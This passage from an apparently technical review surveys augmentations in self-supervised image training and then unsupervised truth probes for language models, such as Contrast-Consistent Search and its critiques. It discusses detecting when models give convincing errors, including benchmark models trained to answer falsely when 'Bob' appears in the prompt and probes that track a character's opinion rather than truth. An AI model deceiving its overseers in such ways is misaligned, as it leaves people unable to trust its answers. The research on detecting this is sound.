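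Blocking the exchange did not make the generated images worse, contrary to what the original explanation predicts. After 800,000 training steps, their FID, a measure of distance from real images on which lower is better, was 25.06 with the exchange blocked and 25.19 without blocking. When the exchange was blocked in both cases, uneven noise still gave a better FID than even noise (25.06 versus 25.81). Jiang and colleagues conclude that uneven noise works mainly as data augmentation. This supports the idea that variety can explain a gain credited to something else, though generating images is a different task from learning representations.

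### Medical and satellite images

If variety is what matters, large collections of medical or satellite images might not need augmentations designed for them. *DINO-MX* (2025), a framework for training vision models with a focus on medicine, discusses evidence that more data, larger models and longer training can make up for a lack of hand-designed augmentations. It also points out that medical models have no standard set of augmentations. Most developers use the defaults in their software, and few test alternatives.

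Siméoni and colleagues applied the DINOv3 algorithm to satellite images and report better results than all earlier approaches. This shows that the method transfers well, but they changed the training images and not the augmentations.

Scale may not remove every shortcut, however, because a shortcut depends on what the two views in a pair share, and a large dataset adds variety only between pairs. In the zebrafish experiment, the network grouped embryos by microscope. Adding images from more microscopes would not change that, since both views in each pair would still come from the same microscope. Pairing images of the same embryo from two microscopes would make the cue unreliable. Changing brightness and contrast separately in each view might also do so.

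### What recent models keep

The leading image models of 2025 and 2026 have not generally adopted the Crop set-up. DINOv3 still trains the network to give matching summaries to large and small crops of an image. In half of the large crops, it also hides 10% to 50% of the patches and trains the network to predict their representations. According to *Growing to See* (2026), the public recipe for training DINOv3 on ImageNet includes colour changes, greyscale, blur, horizontal flips and solarization, which inverts bright pixels. SimCLR used most of these too. The recipe is for a ViT-L, so the main DINOv3 model, which has 6.7 billion parameters and reached 88.4% on ImageNet, may have used different colour settings.

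DINOv3 also applies one random change to patch positions instead of pixels. The network receives the coordinates of each patch, and training scales the whole coordinate grid by a random factor between 0.5 and 2. Siméoni and colleagues use this to make the model robust to differences in resolution, scale and shape. This transformation is also chosen by hand, although it doesn't alter the image.

Matching whole-image summaries had a cost in long training runs. Accuracy on ImageNet kept rising, but segmentation became worse after about 200,000 steps. The representations of individual patches grew more similar to the summary of the whole image, and so said less about their own part of the picture. Siméoni and colleagues added a loss called Gram anchoring:

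‖XₛXₛᵀ − XₜXₜᵀ‖²

Each row of Xₛ is the current network's representation of one patch, scaled to length 1, and Xₜ holds the representations from an earlier version of the network. The products XₛXₛᵀ and XₜXₜᵀ contain the similarities between all pairs of patches. The loss keeps those similarities close to their earlier values but lets the representations change. Segmentation improved within 10,000 steps. The views were the same throughout, so the balance between objectives also affects which shared information the network keeps.

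Other recent methods differ in how much they depend on hand-designed views. The Web-SSL networks of Fan and colleagues keep the DINOv2 method. V-JEPA 2 extends masked prediction in representation space to video. *LeJEPA* (2025), despite its name, learns from several crops of each image. It reports 77.1% on ImageNet with a ViT-L and 78.5% with a larger convolutional network, and better transfer to other tasks than I-JEPA despite a smaller model and shorter training.

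Specialised models tend to adapt the list of augmentations to their images:

- **Cells.** *Self-supervised Pretraining of Cell Segmentation Models* (2026) keeps resized crops, mirroring, and changes in brightness and contrast. It solarizes 10% of views but blurs only 1%.
- **Galaxies.** *Self-Supervised Representation Learning for JWST Galaxy Images and Low Resolution Spectra* (2026) trains DINOv2 with rotations, flips and artificial sky noise. Flipping a galaxy upside down makes sense in a way that flipping a living room does not. The crops have fixed sizes and the method doesn't resize them, as in the Crop set-up.
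- **Mild colour changes.** *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder* (2026) changes saturation and contrast by at most 20% and shifts hue only slightly.

The galaxy researchers chose their settings after preliminary runs and did not tune them further. These examples therefore show what developers choose, but not that each choice is necessary.

Resized crops remain the most common choice, and they change more than position and scale. Choi, Lee and Lee (2025), in *Training-free Detection of AI-generated images via Cropping Robustness*, found that resizing considerably alters the differences between neighbouring pixels, even when the crop covers almost the whole picture. A network trained on such crops should learn to ignore some of this fine detail. Choi and colleagues reasoned that the network would ignore it less well in generated images, because it learned from real photographs.

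To test this, they weakened the finest detail in small sections of an image and measured how much DINOv2's representation changed. Across nine image generators, this score ranked a real image above a generated one 83% of the time on average, compared with 70% for the best other method that needed no training. For one generator, DALL-E 3, it did worse than chance, at 42%. The average result fits the idea that resized crops teach insensitivity to fine detail. A DINOv2 network from the Crop set-up would test this idea directly, because it never had to match views resized by different amounts.

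## Truth probes and the transformations they are tested against

The choice of transformations also matters when researchers want to know whether a language model internally separates true statements from false ones. People can check a model's answer about geography but may be unable to check its answer about a long proof. Without reliable labels, researchers can't train a classifier on right and wrong answers, and rewarding answers that look right may teach the model to produce convincing errors. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed searching inside the model for a feature that is logically consistent in the way truth is.

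A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every word or word fragment. A truth probe is a small classifier that uses these activations to predict whether a statement is true. Training one normally requires statements labelled true or false. Burns and colleagues replaced the labels with the logical rule that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values.

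### How Contrast-Consistent Search works

Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), has six steps.

1. Take a yes-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" (x⁺) and once with the answer "No" (x⁻). The two texts form a contrast pair.
2. Pass both texts through the language model, whose weights stay fixed, and record the activations at the end of each text.
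3. Average the activations of all the "Yes" texts and subtract this average from each of them. Do the same separately for the "No" texts.
4. Give each result to a probe p, which computes a weighted sum, adds a constant and squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1.
5. Adjust the probe to minimise the average, over all pairs, of

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

6. To answer a question, average p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), and choose "Yes" if the result is above 0.5.

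The first term of the loss encourages consistency by penalizing probabilities for a statement and its negation that don't add up to 1. The second encourages confidence by penalizing cases where neither probability is close to 0. The table shows the loss for four probes.

| Probe | Correct answer | p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Yes | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
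| Good | No | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Stuck at 0.5 | Either | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always near 0 | Either | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.0025 | 0.8125 |
| Reads only the word "Yes" | Either | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

The loss penalises the probe that always outputs 0.5 and the one that rejects everything. But the probe that detects only the word "Yes" has exactly the same loss as the good probe, although its answer to every question is "Yes".

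The loss also doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and kept the higher accuracy, so a CCS probe can't score below 50%.

### Removing the "Yes" cue

Step 3 is meant to stop the probe from reading the answer word. Suppose one number in the activations rises by 4 when the text ends in "Yes", and also rises by 1 when the text is true and falls by 1 when it is false. The table shows that number before and after normalisation.

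| Text | Before | After, if half the correct answers are "Yes" | After, if 90% are "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends in "Yes", true | 5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Ends in "Yes", false | 3 | −1 | −1.8 |
| Ends in "No", true | 1 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Ends in "No", false | −1 | −1 | −0.2 |

When the correct answers are split evenly between "Yes" and "No", the normalised number depends only on truth. If 90% of the correct answers are "Yes", most pairs consist of the first and last rows, and the gap between those rows shrinks from 2 to 0.4. The gap shrinks because the average of the "Yes" texts now contains much of the truth signal, so subtracting that average removes much of the signal too.

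Burns and colleagues balanced the answers in their datasets, which normally requires labels. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports that imbalance in the training data can worsen the performance of CCS, and argues that the method may therefore not be truly unsupervised.

A contrast pair is like a positive pair in image training, except that the two outputs should be opposite instead of alike. In the earlier notation for equivariance, negation is the transformation T, and the matching operation T′ turns p into 1 − p. Normalisation, much like colour distortion in SimCLR, removes an easy cue that could satisfy the objective by itself. But colour distortion scrambles its cue separately in each view, while normalisation subtracts only an average. Contrast pairs also have less influence than positive pairs do in image training, because they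 train only the probe and leave the language model unchanged.

### Accuracy against direct answers

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets covering sentiment, topics, entailment, story endings, reading questions and common sense. Their baseline was zero-shot answering, which takes the answer the model gives a higher probability. Models often favour one answer word, so a calibrated version of this baseline moves the threshold until the answers split evenly. The table omits the model T0, which had already been trained on nine of the ten datasets.

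| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Top principal component | Logistic regression with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 65.7% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 77.0% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 60.8% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 68.3% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 78.8% | 89.8% |
| Mean | 67.2% | 71.2% | 70.1% | 83.7% |

CCS beat calibrated zero-shot answers by 4 points on average, but T5 alone accounted for more than 60% of that gain. Logistic regression, trained with labels on the same activations, scored 12.5 points higher than CCS. The activations therefore contained much more usable information than CCS found.

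CCS was least accurate on GPT-J, the only model in the study with the decoder-only design of the GPT and LLaMA series. Bashkansky et al. (2023) investigated this weakness in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* and reported better results on models that generate text one token at a time.

### Contrast pairs or the consistency loss?

The principal-component column comes from a simpler method, which subtracts one activation in each pair from the other and finds the direction along which these differences vary most. It has no explicit consistency loss, yet its average accuracy was only 1.1 points below that of CCS.

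Emmons (2023) drew attention to this result. As Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) summarise his point in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, standard methods are about 97–98% as effective as CCS, so the contrast pairs may account for much of CCS's performance. That percentage slightly overstates how close the methods are, because guessing already gives 50%. The principal component keeps about 95% of CCS's advantage over guessing. Farquhar and colleagues' experiments largely support Emmons. Many methods that look for the main difference between two texts will find truth if the texts differ in little else.

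The simpler method does reward consistency indirectly, as EleutherAI, a research group, has shown. Let a and b be the scores of a statement and its negation along some direction. Then

Var(a − b) = Var(a) + Var(b) − 2Cov(a,b)

The method maximises the left side, which is large when scores are spread out and when a tends to be high where b is low.

Fry et al. (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, also found that the exact form of the loss is not essential. Their alternative loss produced probe weights very similar to those of CCS at one setting and appeared more accurate at another, though the accuracy result is tentative.

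Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested the two CCS terms separately on Llama-2-7B, using five datasets on which the full method works well. Depending on the dataset, average accuracy was 81% to 100% with only the confidence term and 60% to 70% with only the consistency term. When they left out the confidence term but used other means to prevent the solution stuck at 0.5, average accuracy was still only 58% to 77%. They argue that the confidence term also steers the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot. A direction along which the activations barely vary is perfectly consistent but contains hardly any information.

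Their method therefore looks for consistency relative to variation. Adding the two activations in a pair cancels a feature that flips sign and doubles one that stays the same, so the method finds the direction along which these sums vary least compared with the individual activations. It has an exact solution, while the result of CCS depends on the probe's random starting weights. On one entailment dataset, CCS accuracy ranged from 49% to 90% over 30 starts.

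The next table shows a case where the simpler method fails. Schouten and Bloem took the activations at the full stop after the answer instead of at the answer.

| Dataset | CCS (median) | Top principal component | Relative consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 92% | 56% | 93% |
| Cities | 98% | 51% | 99% |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 53% | 93% |

In these datasets, a lower-ranked component was at least 92% accurate, so the truth feature was present but another feature varied more. Emmons's conclusion therefore depends on truth being the most prominent difference within the pairs. When it isn't, a consistency requirement can matter a lot.

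CCS can learn a feature other than truth if that feature flips just as reliably. COPA is a dataset of questions about which of two events is the more plausible cause or effect of a third. CCS had a median accuracy of 55% on it. Schouten and Bloem looked at the examples with the most extreme scores and found that their best direction tracked sentiment. For example, the options after "The host served dinner to his guests" were that the guests went hungry or that they were gracious. The second-best direction gave the right answer 70% of the time. The difference in sentiment had hidden the difference in plausibility, much as the background hid the digit in Colourful Moving-MNIST.

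### Probes that fail under negation

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested probes trained with and without labels on negated sentences. They first trained probes on labelled statements without negation, using activations from LLaMA 30b. On scientific facts left out of training, these probes were 81–83% accurate, depending on the layer. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37–41%.

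Accuracy below 50% suggests that the probes often classified a negated sentence the same way as the original. Levinstein and Herrmann then added the original facts to the training data, along with negated statements about companies. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to 53–60%.

They next trained CCS on pairs of plain sentences and their negations. The probes reached a very low loss, but their accuracy was only 50–57%. In the last layer, the average output was 0.968 for sentences without a negation and 0.035 for those with one. The probes had learned to detect negation, which is the same failure as reading only the word "Yes".

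Normalisation should have prevented this, because subtracting each set's average activation gives the two sets of training texts the same average score under a linear probe, before the score is squeezed between 0 and 1. A linear probe therefore can't place one whole set above 0.5 and the other below it. The probes that produced these figures had a hidden layer, which can also pick up differences in how the activations are spread around the average. That may explain the failure, although Levinstein and Herrmann report similar outcomes with other set-ups.

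Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that the language model matters more than the probe. They trained simple probes on labelled affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. With Llama-2-7B, the probes failed on all six topics. They succeeded on four with Llama-3.1-8B, on five with Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six with the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-70B, though success only meant doing better than chance. The results show that stronger models represent truth more consistently, but they don't show that a label-free method would find the right feature, because these probes were trained with labels.

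A failure to transfer doesn't prove that a model lacks a consistent truth feature either. Bao and colleagues' probes failed on city statements in Llama-2-7B, but Schouten and Bloem found a direction in the same model that clearly separates true city statements from false ones, with or without a negation. They used a different layer, and their method learned from a wider set of changes, since they varied both the country and the presence of "not" for each city. The next table starts from "Paris is in France" and shows how three features respond to these changes.

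| New statement | Truth | Presence of "not" | Whether city and country match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is not in France | Flips | Flips | Stays |
| Paris is in Spain | Flips | Stays | Flips |
| Paris is not in Spain | Stays | Flips | Flips |

Adding "not" to a statement rules out a probe that only matches cities with countries, but it does not rule out a negation detector. Changing the country instead rules out only the negation detector. Making both changes tests for both shortcuts, because truth should stay the same while either shortcut's output would change. Schouten and Bloem's method recovered all three features as separate directions, with truth first. A human simulator, which reports what a human evaluator would believe, would still pass all three tests wherever people know the facts.

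### Agreement across paraphrases

Paraphrasing is the closest counterpart to image augmentation. EleutherAI describes paraphrases as data augmentation that changes a statement's surface form but preserves its truth value. In spring 2023, a team from EleutherAI and elsewhere began building on CCS with VINC (Variance, Invariance, Negative Covariance). A later version, VINC-S, can also use labels.

The method takes several paraphrases of each statement and of its negation. It scores them along a direction w, which has length 1, and chooses w to maximise

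α × variance − β × paraphrase disagreement − γ × negation covariance + σ × label separation

- **Variance** measures how widely the average scores of different statements are spread, and likewise for their negations.
- **Paraphrase disagreement** is the variance of the scores within each group of paraphrases. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 for one claim have a variance of 0.08, while identical scores have none.
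- **Negation covariance** is low when statements with high scores have negations with low scores.
- **Label separation** measures how far apart the average true and false statements are. Setting σ to zero gives the version without labels.

The first and third terms, equally weighted, give the principal-component method. All four terms are quadratic in w, so the best direction is the leading eigenvector of a single matrix and can be found without random starts. Before solving for this direction, the team also erased linear information about which member of a pair and which paraphrase each activation came from. This extends the normalisation in CCS to a second unwanted cue, the choice of paraphrase.

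The method was tested on a benchmark from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023). The benchmark's models make systematic errors when "Bob" appears in the prompt but answer truthfully when "Alice" does. The probes were trained on easy questions with "Alice" and had to identify true answers to hard questions with "Bob". They were scored by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true answer above a random false one, so guessing would get 0.5.

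| Terms used | AUROC, averaged over layers |
|---|---|
| Variance, without negation covariance | 0.648 |
| Label separation only | 0.63 |
| Variance and negation covariance | 0.611 |

These figures come from prompts with a standardised format. The first row covers every setting that used variance but not negation covariance, whatever weight it gave to paraphrases. Paraphrase agreement evidently added little once the objective included variance. Considering all the experiments, EleutherAI says only that paraphrase agreement "might be slightly useful", and calls the empirical side of the project largely unsuccessful. It also cites later work by Burns and others, who found paraphrase agreement unhelpful when a strong model learns from a weaker one's labels.

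The negation term made results worse across layers. Schouten and Bloem's method also rewards negative covariance between a statement and its negation, but it worked very well on several datasets. They tested their probes on data similar to the training data, while EleutherAI tested whether probes still worked on harder questions in prompts that elicit false answers. A transformation can help find a feature in one setting without making the probe reliable in another.

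The benchmark may also understate what paraphrases can do, because the probes were trained on activations at the answer, a position the models' fine-tuning had not covered. EleutherAI suggests retesting paraphrase agreement on more capable models, which should be more likely to treat equivalent statements alike.

Even perfect agreement across paraphrases would rule out only features that depend on wording. It would not usually rule out sentiment, because a good paraphrase keeps the sentiment of the original.

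### Prompt templates and misleading context

Burns and colleagues used 8 to 13 prompt templates for each dataset and normalised the activations separately for each template. The standard deviation of accuracy across templates was 3.2 points for CCS and 6.1 for calibrated zero-shot answers, so CCS was less sensitive to the format. But stable accuracy around 71% doesn't show that the probe found truth and nothing else. Farquhar and colleagues found that using several templates did not systematically improve the results, and used only one in their main experiments.

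A different test adds false statements before a question. The correct answer stays the same, but a model that imitates its context may begin to answer wrongly. Burns and colleagues added a list of absurd answers, including that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. UnifiedQA's calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

That result came from activations in UnifiedQA's encoder. With decoder activations, CCS's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, so its robustness depended on which activations the probe used. A list of correct answers had a similar effect on the model's outputs, so the absurd list may have disrupted the model because it was unusual rather than because it was false. The test supports the claim that CCS can resist a distracting context, but it is weaker evidence about lying.

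### Changes of task

A probe that reads truth should also work on tasks it wasn't trained on. When Burns and colleagues trained CCS on Amazon reviews, it averaged 71.8% accuracy across datasets, slightly better than when they trained it on each dataset separately. This is evidence against the probe relying on cues specific to one dataset, though they renormalised the activations for each new dataset.

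Results from probes trained with labels conflict. Bao and colleagues report that probes trained on simple statements also work on question answering. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that linear classifiers for answer correctness fail to transfer across tasks. The second result concerns the activations that lead a model to produce correct or incorrect answers, and these may differ from its activations when it reads a true or false statement.

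### Logical relations and translation

Conjunctions can show which end of a probe's scale means "true", which the CCS loss does not determine. If a probe puts two statements at opposite ends, one must be true and the other false, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement. The end where the probe puts the combined statement is therefore the false end. Burns and colleagues described this idea but did not use it in their main evaluation. Bashkansky et al. used conjunctions to make CCS fully unsupervised.

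Conjunctions also help distinguish a truth probe from a negation detector. "Cats are mammals and Paris is in Spain" contains no negation, so a negation detector would classify it the same way as either of its parts, while a truth probe should classify it as false. Bao and colleagues found that labelled probes trained on single statements did better than chance on both "and" and "or" statements in Llama-3.1-8B, though they did worse on "or" for three of the topics. Because those probes were trained with labels, a label-free probe still has to pass the same test.

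Entailment would add another constraint. "Rex is a dog" entails "Rex is an animal", so a consistent probe should never give the first a higher probability than the second. The entailment datasets in these experiments contain questions about whether one passage follows from another, but the experiments treat these like any other yes-no questions and don't test the constraint. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that enforcing all the laws of probability would rule out some false candidates but still wouldn't isolate truth. Farquhar and colleagues proved that any yes-no property of the questions can minimise the CCS loss.

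Translation changes wording more than paraphrase does, since it replaces nearly every word and often changes the grammar too. A probe that classified a claim the same way in English and Spanish would be unlikely to depend on English phrasing. None of these experiments tests whether probes do this. CCS scores about 99% on a dataset called sp_en_trans, but that dataset contains statements about the meanings of Spanish words, so it tests knowledge of translation rather than whether a probe classifies a claim the same way after it is translated.

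## Other features that pass the same consistency test

CCS assumes that few features other than truth reverse when the answer changes from "Yes" to "No". In December 2023, Farquhar and colleagues proved that any yes-no feature of a question can pass this test, then examined which features CCS finds in practice.

### Any yes-no feature can minimise the loss

Take any rule h that gives each question a 1 or a 0, such as whether it mentions an animal. Define a probe by

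p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h

The two outputs always add up to 1, and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the CCS loss are zero, their lowest possible value. The probe's answer to each question is h, which need not be related to the correct answer.

A second theorem shows that an existing probe can be converted into one that follows any chosen rule, without changing the loss. The conversion replaces both of the probe's outputs, p(x⁺) and p(x⁻), with 1 minus their values wherever its answer differs from the rule. The table shows this for a probe that answers three questions correctly. Each cell gives p(x⁺), then p(x⁻).

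| Question | Correct answer | Mentions an animal | Truth probe | Animal probe | Loss of either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | Yes | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Is Paris in France? | Yes | No | 0.8, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.9 | 0.02 |
| Do spiders have six legs? | No | Yes | 0.2, 0.9 | 0.8, 0.1 | 0.02 |

The proof uses a slightly corrected loss. The original confidence term rewards outputs near 0 but not near 1, so a probe with a constant output has its lowest loss at 0.4. Farquhar and colleagues made the term symmetric and also used that version in their experiments.

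The animal probe's output is high when a text mentions an animal and ends in "Yes", or mentions none and ends in "No". This combination is called an exclusive or (XOR). Normalisation removes the average effect of the answer word but leaves the combination in place if about half the questions mention animals. Truth has the same form, because a text is true if the correct answer is yes and it ends in "Yes", or if the correct answer is no and it ends in "No". A loss that ruled out all such combinations would therefore also rule out truth.

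Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems show only that these probes exist. Training may not find them, and a linear probe may be unable to express them. Saunshi and colleagues' theorem about image augmentations has a similar limit.

### What the probes learned

Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments on three language models: Chinchilla (70 billion parameters), T5-11B, and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B fine-tuned to follow instructions. Besides CCS, they tested the top principal component and k-means, which sorts the differences between paired activations into two clusters. They ran each method with 50 random seeds.

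**Random words.** They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts about IMDb film reviews and "Shed" to the rest. With Chinchilla, the methods had been good at telling whether a review was positive from ordinary prompts, but with the added words their accuracy fell to about 50%. The principal component and k-means separated the prompts by the added word instead. Many CCS probes also did this, with 100% accuracy, while others did not, even though the probes differed only in their starting weights.

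The effect was weaker on DBpedia, where the task is to name a text's topic. There, the correct answer was more prominent in Chinchilla's activations than the added word, and the principal component and k-means both found the correct answer. The effect was also weaker in T5-FLAN-XXL, though some of its CCS probes still learned the added words.

**A stated opinion.** The next prompts described Alice as an expert at judging reviews and gave her verdict, which was positive or negative at random. The probes mostly predicted Alice's verdict rather than the review's sentiment. One statement of her opinion was enough with Chinchilla and T5-11B, while the researchers used five with T5-FLAN-XXL. They note that the probes may not represent Alice's opinion itself, since a probe that checks whether the answer word matches the word in her verdict would give the same results.

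An opinion that the prompt only implies can also pass the consistency test. In the DBpedia experiment, the prompt contained worked examples in which Alice named topics correctly unless the topic was a company, and it explained that she was an anti-capitalist who avoided that answer. Half of the test texts were about companies, and the prompt didn't give her answers to them. With Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would give about companies but did relatively well on other topics. The principal component and k-means stayed accurate. T5-FLAN-XXL's probes also stayed accurate, while T5-11B's did poorly on the other topics even without the anti-capitalist Alice.

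The last test varied the prompt's wording instead of adding a distractor. It compared a plain prompt with two others on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. One told the model to interpret questions literally and avoid myths, and the other said that a Professor Smith had been given those instructions. Both of these prompts improved accuracy with Chinchilla, especially for the principal component and k-means. The differences were less systematic in the other models.

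Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, ran a similar test on Mistral-7B with a set of true and false claims. The principal component's accuracy was 66% with the plain prompt and 79% with either the literal instructions or the professor prompt. CCS scored 66% with the plain prompt, 73% with the literal instructions and 76% with the professor prompt. A classifier trained with labels scored 81% with all three. The information was therefore equally available each time, but the wording affected how well the label-free methods found it.

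### Prominence and how to test for it

Farquhar and colleagues conclude that these methods find whatever feature is most prominent in the activations. Truth can be that feature, but the consistency requirement doesn't guarantee it. As further evidence, CCS and the principal component agreed more often than independent classifiers with the same accuracies would, even though only CCS has a consistency loss. In image training, too, features that are easy to learn can suppress others.

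Laurito and colleagues define a salient feature as a direction along which the activations vary a lot. Salience in this sense can't explain every result, because in Schouten and Bloem's full-stop test, CCS found truth but the top principal component did not. Consistency can therefore rule out a salient feature that doesn't reverse with the answer, but it can't distinguish between two features that both do.

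Farquhar and colleagues propose their modified prompts as sanity checks for future methods. A researcher adds a feature unrelated to the correct answer, then scores the probe on both that feature and truth. Comparing several reasonable prompts is another check. A researcher who measures only accuracy on truth can miss a problem. In the implied-opinion test, for example, the principal component was accurate, but Chinchilla's activations formed four clusters that a method could have divided by topic or by Alice's opinion.

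In a post about the paper, Farquhar and colleagues gave a probability above 95% that CCS would not directly help to implement alignment strategies, and 70% that unsupervised consistency methods in general would not. These numbers are informed opinions from a poll of five of the paper's authors, not experimental results.

Burns suggested that few features would pass the consistency test, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect the list to be long, because representing the beliefs of many groups and people helps a model predict text.

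### What a linear probe can read

The theorems cover every possible probe, but CCS normally uses a linear one, which can't always learn the XOR. Suppose a model represents the added word along one direction and the answer word along another, so that the four combinations form the corners of a square. The XOR probe has to separate one diagonal pair, "Banana, Yes" and "Shed, No", from the other, which no straight line can do. A linear probe can learn the XOR only if the model also represents it along a separate direction.

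Rohin Shah, one of Farquhar's co-authors, claimed that models represent the XOR of two features even when they have no obvious use for it. Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, ran experiments to disprove this claim but reports that Shah was right. A linear probe is therefore less restricted than the square suggests.

The restriction may still help if these incidental combinations are weakly represented. A commenter on Marks's post argued that basic features are more prominent than features derived from them, and that CCS relies on truth being a basic feature despite its XOR form. That could protect a probe from an odd combination like the one with "Banana", but less so from a character's opinion, which is useful for a model to represent. This defence assumes that truth is more prominent than the other features that pass the test, which researchers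 can't check without labels.

### Removing a distractor before probing

Laurito and colleagues tried to remove distracting features from the activations before training a probe. Their method, cluster normalisation, works as follows.

1. Average the two activations in each contrast pair. Features that reverse between the two texts cancel out, while those present in both, such as an added word, remain.
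2. Group the averages with a clustering algorithm that doesn't need to know the number of clusters in advance.
3. Normalise the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts separately within each cluster.
4. Train CCS or find the top principal component as usual.

Suppose the difference between the two activations in a pair is +1 or −1 along the truth direction, depending on the correct answer. Along another direction, it is +3 for "Banana" and −3 for "Shed". The variances are 1 and 9, so the top principal component separates the words. If the clustering puts all the "Banana" pairs together, the difference along the word direction is always +3 within that cluster, and subtracting the cluster's average reduces it to 0. The difference along the truth direction still varies between +1 and −1.

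The table gives average accuracy on the correct answer with Mistral-7B. The random-word and opinion tests use IMDb reviews, and the last two rows use the plain prompt from the wording test.

| Test | Method | Usual normalisation | Cluster normalisation | Classifier with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | Principal component | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
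| Alice's opinion | Principal component | 68% | 69% | 85% |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| No distractor | Principal component | 66% | 66% | 81% |
| No distractor | CCS | 66% | 65% | 81% |

Laurito and colleagues found that cluster normalisation worked very well against random words and helped CCS against Alice's opinion. They also found the original problem to be milder than Farquhar and colleagues had. Only a few of the Mistral-7B probes followed Alice's opinion, though CCS still did badly on sentiment. They could not reproduce the DBpedia result on any of three models.

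In a later test, however, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues added a professor's opinion to maths problems and found that cluster normalisation did not appreciably improve either CCS or the principal component (*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, 2026).

The method works without a list of distractors, but it assumes that distractors form clusters and that the pair averages contain no information about the correct answer. Laurito and colleagues say the second assumption seems to hold in practice but may need further study. It looks doubtful for film reviews, because both texts in a pair share the review's sentiment, just as they share an added word. If the algorithm had grouped the reviews by sentiment, normalisation would have removed the answer the probe was meant to find. Laurito and colleagues also say their method does not separate a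 model's knowledge from knowledge it simulates for a character.

### Varying the distractor while keeping the answer fixed

A researcher who knows the distractor can vary it between views of the same example. In the random-word experiment, each review came with only one of the two words, so a probe could rely on the word and still give consistent answers. If every review appeared once with "Banana" and once with "Shed", and training penalised any change of answer between the two versions, the word probe would be penalised on every review and a truth probe on none. SimCLR's colour distortion makes colour unreliable in much the same way.

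The researcher has to know what to vary and be able to vary it without changing the correct answer. It is easy to reverse Alice's verdict, but much harder to change the political leaning of a factual claim without changing the claim. The penalty has no effect on distractors that nobody thought to vary.

### Labels that predict one another

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) added a different requirement. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), doesn't probe activations. It searches for a set of true-or-false labels that make sense together according to a pretrained model, then uses them to prompt or fine-tune that model. The search maximises

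α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

Mutual predictability is the sum of the log probabilities that the model assigns to each example's label, given all the other labelled examples. The constant α sets its weight.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with two pairs of opposing claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, or the reverse, and that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, or the reverse. Only one claim in each pair can be true, which leaves four ways to label them. Labels that favour honesty and correct code fit a single concept, so each makes the other easier to predict. The model's learned meaning of "harmless" also makes these labels more likely than the opposite set, whereas the CCS loss can't distinguish between the two sets.

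Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. Label a few examples at random, typically eight, and resolve any contradictions.
2. Pick another example, which may already have a label, and give it the label the model finds most likely given the rest.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent alternatives and keep the one with the highest score.
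4. Accept the change if it raises the total score. If it lowers the score, accept it only with some probability, which shrinks as the loss grows and as the search continues.
5. Repeat from step 2.

The table compares models fine-tuned or prompted with ICM's labels to models given reference labels. The reference labels are the benchmark's correct labels, except on Alpaca, where crowdworkers provided them. Wen and colleagues used Llama models with 8 billion parameters for maths and 70 billion for misconceptions and chatbot replies.

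| Task | ICM | Reference labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the better chatbot reply (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |
| Which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% | n/a |

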